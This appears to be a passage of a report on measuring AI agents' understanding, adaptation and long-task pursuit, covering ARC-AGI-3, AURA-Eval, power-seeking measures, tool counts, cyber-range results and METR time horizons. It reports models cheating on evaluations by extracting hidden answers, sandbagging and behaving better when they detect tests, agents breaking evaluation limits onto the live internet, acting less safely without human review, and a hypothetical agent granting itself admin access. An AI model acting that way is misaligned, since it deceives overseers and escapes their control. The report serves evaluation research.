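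In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could win, but found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the mechanics. This suggests that most of the earlier failures came from not understanding the game, and that planning was a smaller obstacle, at least in games of this size.

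### Whether the model or the scaffold does the understanding

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by about 30 points, although the underlying model is the same. The adapted setup supplies no rules, hints or strategies for the games. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses a long history so that the model can keep using earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why it matters that a system can keep its earlier reasoning. In the official setup at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part was also dropped. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score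 on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this account. In the standard setup it scored 17.5% on low effort and 62.7% on maximum, but in the adapted setup every level of effort scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Extra thinking seems to have partly made up for lost memory. (The pattern isn't perfectly tidy, since with reasoning switched off the model scored 35.2% in the standard setup, twice its low-effort score.)

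The model draws inferences, and the scaffold determines whether they accumulate. Both are necessary because building a world model takes many observations, and an agent that forgets them never finishes building it. In the same way, a person with severe amnesia might reason well about each move in a game and still never learn the game.

Other scaffolds contribute more than memory. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold, Schema, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 95.35% on the public games, although they reran the games with weaker scores using more reasoning and kept the better score. Schema supplies a method of investigation, but the model still has to discover the rules.

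Some scaffolds supply the understanding for the model. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that one handcrafted scaffold took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. Its designers had built it around a few public games, and their insights didn't carry over.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup is fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that models can be compared fairly. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, because a model tested alone may not behave as it will in use. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

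For risk assessment, testing the whole system is better than relying on the standard score, which is useful mainly as a warning. An assessor who had seen only the 7.8% score in July would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly cope with an unfamiliar environment. But two settings that its developer already used in its own products made it far more capable, so a user would have had to add little to get the same improvement.

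### Whether the puzzles were really unfamiliar

A high test score shows that a model can understand an unfamiliar context only if the test was unfamiliar to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this is now only partly true of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This is the correct code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt neither gave the code nor mentioned ARC. Keeping the test items secret isn't enough to prevent this, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning. Very little in the test would then be new to the model, even if it had never seen a test item.

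Practicing on ARC-AGI-3's public games is weaker preparation for its private ones, which are more difficult and share few rules with them. Skill at the older puzzles doesn't automatically carry over either. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

None of this rules out training on home-made games in the same style. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team Tufa Labs won the benchmark's own competition with 72.56%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built systems that run under tight limits on computing power. The winning score is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the two systems faced different private games. Since a specialized system can score in the seventies, such a score doesn't prove a general ability to make sense of new places.

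OpenAI offers evidence from outside the benchmark: GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model may have read a lot about the original. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the recent ARC-AGI-3 scores, though familiarity with the genre probably explains part of them. Outsiders can't reliably estimate how much because they can't inspect the training data.

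How much familiarity matters depends on how the score is used. Someone measuring general intelligence in Chollet's sense has to discount familiarity, since it counts as priors. Someone assessing an agent on a company network may not care how the agent came to understand networks. Agents have probably seen far more server logs than strange grid games, so ARC-AGI-3 might understate how well they would cope on a network. The problem is a setting that looks familiar but differs in one important respect, such as a network where an engineer has moved the database and left the old one running. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, which real settings often lack. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the robustness of the model's symbolic world models the key open question.

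### Noticing a risk and acting safely on it

Misunderstanding a rule in a game loses the player a level, but in most jobs an agent also has to understand what its actions could damage. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents notice such risks and, separately, whether they then act safely.

The researchers began with 157 records of agents using tools, none of which involved an attacker. They cut each record off at a critical moment and asked a model to write the agent's next thought and action. Then they changed one feature of the situation at a time. In one record, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original and a monitor in an intensive care unit in an altered version. Because the request is the same in both, an agent will treat it differently only if it understands what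 the computer is being used for.

Six kinds of change affected the risk: how harmful the action is in itself, how many people or things it touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. Shang and colleagues also wrote paired versions of many situations, one in which the agent could safely do what the user asked and one in which it could not. The pairs expose an agent that looks safe only because it refuses everything. They tested 20 models on the full set of 1,249 items.

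A panel of three language models graded the answers. It rated the written thought on four levels, from no sign of the risk to a clear statement of what might go wrong, and separately judged whether the action was safe. A larger panel of five models agreed with human graders on 78.6% of the safety judgements but only 68.2% of the judgements about noticing the risk, so the results for actions are more reliable.

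| Share of unsafe actions | A safe way to comply exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

("Open-weight" models are ones that anybody can download and run. These figures leave out models with special safety training.)

When models acted unsafely, it was most often because they missed the risk and carried out the request, which is a failure of understanding. Models generally acted more safely when their written reasoning treated the risk as a concern. But Llama-3.1-8B-Inst, a small open-weight model, still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the likely harm. More knowledge of the situation wouldn't have helped in those cases, since the model had already described the danger. The cause may be its priorities or its ability to find another way to proceed.

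Removing human review had a particularly large effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original situation, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe when nobody could check the action before it took effect. In one example, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside a company sent it once the user had approved the transfer in advance and gone offline, although the data was just as sensitive. An agent that relies on someone else to catch mistakes may look careful in a supervised trial but become less careful when the company stops supervising it.

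These are single decisions, and an agent working for hours might notice a danger later or make further mistakes. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what it considered. Still, the separate grades are much more useful than one safety score, because an agent that misses risks might only need better information about its surroundings, whereas an agent that sees them and carries on needs different training or tighter permissions.

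### Knowing its own situation

The four levels of noticing in AURA-Eval draw on research into *situation awareness*, which is how people such as pilots understand what is happening around them. AI safety researchers use the confusingly similar term *situational awareness* for a system's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching it. The backup agent needs a little situational awareness to do its job, and it would have more if it knew that an administrator read its command log each morning, or that the "company network" was a copy built to test it.

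Skill at understanding an environment doesn't guarantee that an agent understands its own situation. An agent might map every server correctly without realizing that its session will end in ten minutes and its unsaved notes will be lost. ARC-AGI-3 tests almost none of this self-knowledge, so assessors have to measure it separately.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents 11 challenges that require a model to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment in order to reach a goal. None of the tested models showed a worrying level of skill. Those models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the method is now more useful than the result.

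Recognizing a test is the form of situational awareness that most directly affects measurement. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats, which is a problem for testing agents.

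A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, when they believe that someone is testing them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that they had linked to recognizing artificial scenarios.

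If a model suspects it is being tested, the effect on its score depends on what the test measures. Results from propensity tests will tend to look too good if the model behaves better when observed. AURA-Eval might have this problem, since a model that thought the intensive care monitor was made up could be more cautious than it would be in a hospital. It could also be less cautious because it believes no patient exists, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

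Capability tests can also overestimate or underestimate a model. A model might aim at whatever the grader rewards, and Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pleasing AI graders and poor at working out what its user wanted. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill than a high score is that it has one, since a model can deliberately lose a game it understands but can't easily win one whose rules it hasn't worked out.

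## Adapting to widen the set of available actions

An agent that understands its situation may still lack the means to change it. The agent repairing the nightly backup may have identified which database to copy but have no program to copy it with. It can then look for a better way to use the commands it has, or try to get new ones.

### Better choices and new choices

If an agent fails to copy a database because the network is busy, it can try again at 3 a.m. or copy the database in smaller pieces. This changes its method but not its action space, because it could already run every command involved. If an administrator installs a backup program, the agent's action space grows, because it can now run a command that would have returned an error an hour earlier.

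A chess player who learns a new opening chooses better among the same legal moves, but a player whose pawn reaches the far side of the board can exchange it for a queen and gain moves that were not available before. A list of the player's legal moves that was accurate before the exchange would be incomplete after it.

The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A script that the agent writes from commands already on the server does nothing that the agent couldn't do by typing those commands one at a time, but it can run every night after the agent's session has ended. A workable test is whether the change lets the agent do something at the next step that it could not do before. The script passes this test, but the retry at 3 a.m. fails it because the agent still has the same commands.

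### Five routes to new actions

An agent can gain new actions by learning a skill, writing a tool, receiving access, acquiring money or computing power, changing its own scaffold, or getting other agents to act for it.

Learning a skill helps when an agent has permission to do something but doesn't know how. A language model can learn a skill by reading, without any retraining. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has no hacking ability but gains some when its instructions include the manual for a hacking program. An administrator checking the agent's account wouldn't notice the change, because its permissions stay the same.

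A tool that an agent writes can outlast the session, and other agents can use it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new agent tool packages in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. People usually decided what those tools should do, so the figures are better evidence that models can write tools than that agents extend their own capabilities.

An AI system's access normally depends on someone else's decision, but a single decision may not control every route. In an example from Stein, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a web browser if it has the user's login details, or by running code with the right access keys. Removing the Drive tool would leave the other two routes open.

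Money and computing power are useful to an agent because they make other actions possible. With money, it can rent a server or pay a person. With computing power, it can run more copies of itself or reason for longer. Longer reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. Payment tools are still a small part of agents' tools, but Stein counted 47 public packages that included them in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

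Changing the scaffold can improve everything an agent does afterwards. OpenAI's staff nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by switching on two settings. An agent with permission to edit its own configuration could have made the same change, and would then have been better able to look for further improvements.

### What a system can do now and what it could come to do

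An assessor who tests an agent with its current tools learns little about what it could do after taking one of these routes. Sharkey and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, separate three kinds of capability to deal with this:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine. A chatbot saved on a disk that nobody has loaded is still absolutely capable of chatting.
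- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could eventually obtain from its present position. GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

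The backup agent has the absolute capability to install software because it knows the commands, but it lacks the contextual capability because its account doesn't have the rights. Installation is a reachable capability if an administrator would agree to a request, or if the password in the old configuration file still works.

Contextual and reachable capabilities can differ greatly. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can interact with the world only by exchanging text with researchers through one terminal. It can do almost nothing directly, but if it is persuasive enough, it may talk the researchers into connecting it to the internet. An agent having few tools is therefore reassuring only if it is also bad at getting more.

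Because the definition says "eventually", it sets no limit on time or money and doesn't specify how likely success has to be. Almost anything is reachable with enough time and money and a low enough required chance of success. An assessor has to set the limits, for example by asking what the agent could do within 24 hours, on a budget of $500, starting from an ordinary account.

Skills also fit the scheme less neatly than access does. Sharkey and colleagues say that new instructions change a system's absolute capabilities, while new affordances change only its contextual and reachable ones. An agent that downloads a program together with its manual gains both at once. The distinction may not matter much to a company concerned mainly that the agent can now do something it couldn't do before.

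Sharkey and colleagues note that a failed test doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability. To test for reachable capabilities, the tester also has to think of the route the system might take. A team that checks whether the agent can break into the administrator's account may never check whether it can get the password by asking for it.

### Counting options in bits

Researchers have tried to put a number on how many options an agent has. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure from information theory:

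empowerment = max I(A; S′)

- A is a sequence of actions of some fixed length, such as the agent's next five commands.
- S′ is the state that follows. In the original version it is what the agent's sensors then register.
- I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the two: the number of bits that the actions carry about the state that follows.
- "max" means taking the highest value over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions.

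Empowerment is the largest number of bits that an agent could send, by its actions, to someone who can see only the outcome. An agent whose actions make no difference can send nothing, so its empowerment is zero.

If the environment is deterministic, meaning that each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, the formula reduces to a count:

empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach)

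Suppose the backup agent's ordinary account lets it control two settings: whether the nightly job is on or off, and whether the job copies the old database or the new one. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 possible states, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An administrator's account adds three more on-off settings, such as whether the old database is running. There are then 2⁵ = 32 possible states, and empowerment rises to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, one for each setting.

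An extra action doesn't increase an agent's empowerment if it does exactly what an existing action does, because the number of reachable states stays the same. Unreliable actions also contribute less than reliable ones. An agent with two reliable buttons that lead to different states has 1 bit of empowerment, but if each button leads to the other's state 11% of the time, the agent has only about half a bit.

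The length of the action sequence also matters. If an administrator always approves access requests, but only after a day, the agent has 2 bits over the next hour and 5 bits over the next two days. Comparing a short horizon with a long one can therefore quantify the difference between contextual and reachable capabilities.

The measure is weak because it treats all states as equally important. Suppose one agent can only create a single empty file and give it a five-letter name. It has 26⁵ possible names, or nearly 12 million, which gives it about 23.5 bits of empowerment. Another agent can keep or delete each of a company's 20 databases, which gives it only 20 bits. An assessor who ranked the two by empowerment would put the first agent above the second, even though the second could do more harm.

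### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, counted what options are worth instead of how many there are. Their measure takes a large collection of possible goals, works out how well an agent could do on each one from its current position, and averages the results:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

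- s is the agent's current state.
- R is a goal, expressed as a reward for being in each state.
- V*(s) is the most total reward that an agent could collect from s under that goal.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it.
- The fraction at the front puts the answer on the same scale as a reward for a single step.

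The simplest case is an agent that picks one of several final states and stays there. If each goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of n states is worth n / (n + 1) on average. The two measures then compare as follows:

| Final states the agent can choose | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 32 | 5 bits | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

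Increasing the number of states from 4 to 32 more than doubles empowerment but raises power by only about a fifth, because four random options usually include a fairly good one already.

Power can also deal with the agent that names files, because millions of possible names add nothing to the agent's score if the chosen goals concern databases and not file names. But someone has to choose the goals, and a different choice can reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a similar problem with the choice of reference computer.

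Power is the better of the two measures for risk assessment, because an assessor usually knows which outcomes would be harmful and can choose goals accordingly. But neither measure is practical for a real company network, because both require a model of every state the agent could reach, and nobody has one. Researchers have instead counted tools, or given agents a task and watched how far they got.

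### What 177,000 tools can do

Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has made the largest count of agent tools so far. It covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers. A server for email might contain one tool that reads messages and another that sends them.

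Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's mark of approval). He added servers from a registry called Smithery and checked coverage against two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removed documentation, unrelated code and other false matches, which left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools. Developers had created them between November 2024 and February 2026.

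The same model sorted the tools by their direct effect. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly download figures in two software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

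| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

These shares cover the whole period, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

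Downloads are a rough guide to use, because an agent may never call the tools on an installed server. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool in the package. About 90% of server downloads were for software development and other IT work, so the trend mostly reflects what programmers were trying out. The direction of the trend is still fairly convincing, because a swing of 38 percentage points is much larger than sorting errors are likely to explain.

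The study provides less evidence about how far any one agent's action space has grown. The number of public tools grew 36-fold in just over a year, but an agent can use only the tools connected to it. The kind of tool also matters more than the number. An agent with one command line can do far more than an agent with a hundred weather lookup tools. Stein also warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own as they need them.

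### What it costs to break into a simulated network

A direct trial avoids some of these problems. For example, testers can have an agent try to break into a computer network, which means gaining access nobody has granted, and record whether it succeeds and what the attempt costs.

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

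The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had not deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attack on a well-defended company could therefore fail or cost much more than $168.

The result doesn't isolate adaptation, since an agent also has to understand a network and follow a plan to get through it. But it specifies a budget, which the definition of reachable capabilities lacks. It also supports the argument about the system behind the terminal, because one model could fully compromise a simulated network that another could not. A list of the affordances each model started with would not have shown this difference.

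### Why a test boundary goes out of date

Testers usually have to decide in advance what counts as part of a system. For a military system, they list the platforms, databases and tools it connects to, test that configuration and certify it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this approach suits agents badly. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and examined the assumptions behind each practice.

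An agent's connections can grow in service as it takes on new tools, data sources or agents, although they are commonly assumed to stay the same after certification. Richard and colleagues imagine a coalition in which another country's system joins a shared network, bringing its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The certified list of connections is then wrong, even if every test result on it was correct.

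New connections also create combinations of tools that nobody has tested. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so doubling the number of tools more than quadruples the work of testing every pair. Some problems appear only when three or more tools interact.

Another assumption is that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system, but agents with lasting memory can change without one being declared. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval group and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own earlier guesses, which it doesn't mark as guesses. Its behaviour now depends on a memory that didn't exist during testing, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version is the same.

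Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. This rule would cover a developer who wants to give an agent internet access, but not an agent that writes itself a script or remembers where it saw a password, because nobody proposed those changes. Richard and colleagues suggest certifying an agent only for a specific role under stated conditions, monitoring it in service and deciding beforehand when the test evidence expires.

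The argument rests on public documents, a dozen interviews and reasoning about how agents work, with no original tests. Classified programmes may already handle some of these problems. The reasoning is still sound, because it depends only on the premise that an agent's tools or memory can change after certification, and many agents are given tools and memory that are meant to change. Boundaries can also fail during a test. In mid-2026, agents exceeded the limits of a cyber evaluation and took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

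### Whether widening options is a sign of danger

Competent people often widen their options by learning new software, asking for keys or saving money, and others don't usually take this as evidence of bad intentions. Similarly, an agent that asks an administrator to install a missing program is doing its job. Stein also says that a large action space is not harmful in itself.

Extra options can even make an agent safer. If the only disk is full, the agent can make room only by deleting something, but access to a second disk lets it make room without losing anything. The results of Shang and colleagues are consistent with this, since the models they tested acted unsafely far more often when they had no safe way to do what the user asked.

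Turner and colleagues' mathematics partly supports the objection. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. One leads to a single final state and the other to a choice of three. If goals assign rewards to the four states at random, the best state lies behind the second door three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes not being switched off. An agent's interest in gaining options is therefore very weak evidence of what it wants them for.

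The same proof shows that more access would help an agent achieve most goals, harmless or not. A harmless goal therefore isn't enough to rule out that an agent will seek more access, although people often offer it as reassurance. The proof concerns agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and it treats goals as if someone had drawn them at random. Developers don't train models that way, so the proof doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

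The objection is right about motives, but an agent can do damage without bad motives. If the backup agent confuses the two databases, it wastes a night copying the wrong one when it has an ordinary account, but it could erase the live database when it has an administrator's password. Its understanding is equally poor in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the extra access.

Assessors can also check whether an agent has gained powers that its task didn't require. Suppose two agents get the backup program installed. One asks the administrator, uses the program and finishes with the same rights it had at the start. The other logs in with the password it found, creates a second administrator account for itself and leaves it in place afterwards. Both backups work, and a test of adaptation might give the two agents the same rating. The extra account could be an oversight or a sign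 of something worse than carelessness, but either way the company has to find and close it.

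## Pursuing a goal through a sequence of actions

Suppose the backup agent has worked out which database to copy and obtained a program that can copy it. To produce a working backup, it still has to turn a one-line request into actions, carry them out in a workable order and notice when one goes wrong.

### From a request to a finished job

The agent starts by interpreting the goal. "Restore the nightly backup" could mean getting tonight's job to finish without an error message, or ensuring that the company can recover its data whenever it needs to. The company almost certainly wants the second, although the first is easier to achieve. Requests also have unstated limits, so an agent that rented a second data centre to make the backup slightly safer would have misread its instructions too.

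Next, the agent divides the goal into subgoals, gives each one a test, and works out which ones have to wait for others:

| Subgoal | Has to wait for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Make room on the disk | Nothing | Free space exceeds the size of the database |
| Write a script for the new server | Nothing | A trial run copies one small table correctly |
| Take a full backup | Room on the disk and a working script | The file is complete |
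| Restore it to a spare directory | The full backup | The newest customer records match the live ones |
| Switch the nightly schedule | A successful restoration | The job runs unattended the next night |
| Delete old copies | A successful unattended run | None that would help, since nobody can undo it |

The agent can make room and write the script in either order, or hand one of those jobs to another agent. Each remaining step depends on the one before it, and the last step is the only irreversible one.

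The agent then acts, checks the result and fixes whatever went wrong. The mistake may lie in a much earlier step or in the agent's understanding of the network, and repeating the last command would not fix it. If the restored copy lacks one table, the script probably skipped it, so the agent has to correct the script and take the backup again. If the newest record is a month old, the agent has copied the wrong database and needs to revise its understanding of the network.

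Checking and repair may be harder for current systems than planning. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents and found that these systems can plan, use tools and break tasks into parts, but have limited ability to detect and correct failures in their own reasoning.

### Why a long sequence is harder than its steps

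Suppose a job takes 100 steps, all of them necessary, and an agent gets each step right with a probability of 0.99. If it never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing the job is:

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An error rate of 1% per step produces an average of one error in a 100-step job, and only about 37% of such jobs have none.

Now suppose the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors. A step ends badly only if the agent makes a mistake and also fails to repair it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each step therefore ends well with a probability of 0.999, and the chance of completing the job is:

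0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The improvement is larger for longer jobs. Without repair, the agent has an even chance of completing a 69-step job. Repair increases that length to 693 steps, although the agent makes mistakes just as often. A rule that limited agents by the number of steps they take would have to account for the effect of repair.

An agent must be good at both noticing and fixing its errors to repair nine in ten of them. If it notices 95% of its errors and can fix 95% of those, it repairs about 90%. Some errors can't be fixed. If five of the 100 steps are deletions that nobody can undo, the chance of success falls from 90% to 86%, and those five steps account for about a third of the failures. An agent should therefore check before it deletes something.

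Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, so the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others. Real errors often cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine networks out of ten, but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong there. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step jobs without repairing anything. Repair would also be less effective on the tenth network, because the agent would judge its work based on the same misunderstanding.

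An assessor can't predict how well an agent will do on a long task from its accuracy on single steps, and so has to test it on long tasks.

### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this ability with the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

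METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied Time Horizon 1.1, a version of the test with 228 tasks. About four people typically attempted each task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR used an expert's estimate.

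An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

- p is the chance that the agent completes a task.
- t is the time that a person needs for it.
- α reflects the agent's overall ability.
- β shows how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer.

At the time horizon, p is one half, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). If α is 6, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. An agent with these values would complete about 75% of half-hour tasks and 29% of two-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be about 24 minutes.

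A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

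If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5's results were very different, so its failures must have clustered on particular tasks. If an agent fails half the tasks of a given length, an assessor should find out which ones, because the agent may be completely reliable at the dangerous ones.

METR also doesn't count a job as long merely because it contains a lot of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task if each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. This makes the horizon a reasonable measure of goal pursuit, although an agent can still fail a task because it doesn't understand it.

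Time horizons have grown very quickly. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at 4 minutes. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that are much longer or more open-ended than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

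### How far to trust the time horizon

The growth in time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because the times of successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail.

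Long horizons are especially uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its test at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models could already do most of the tasks. With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but METR estimated how long people would take on them, and estimates for week-long tasks are hard to check.

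Equal increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from successes and failures, and compared it with the time humans take to do the task. Difficulty rose steadily with time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model would therefore need much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

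Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to interpret. According to METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (2026), the model sometimes looked for the answer instead of solving the task. It once extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and it used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run with the same scaffold, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures understates how well the model can reach a target by any means available, while counting them as successes overstates how well it does the work that people wanted.

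The most serious criticism is that the tasks are tidier than real work. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that the models could reliably handle only jobs that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

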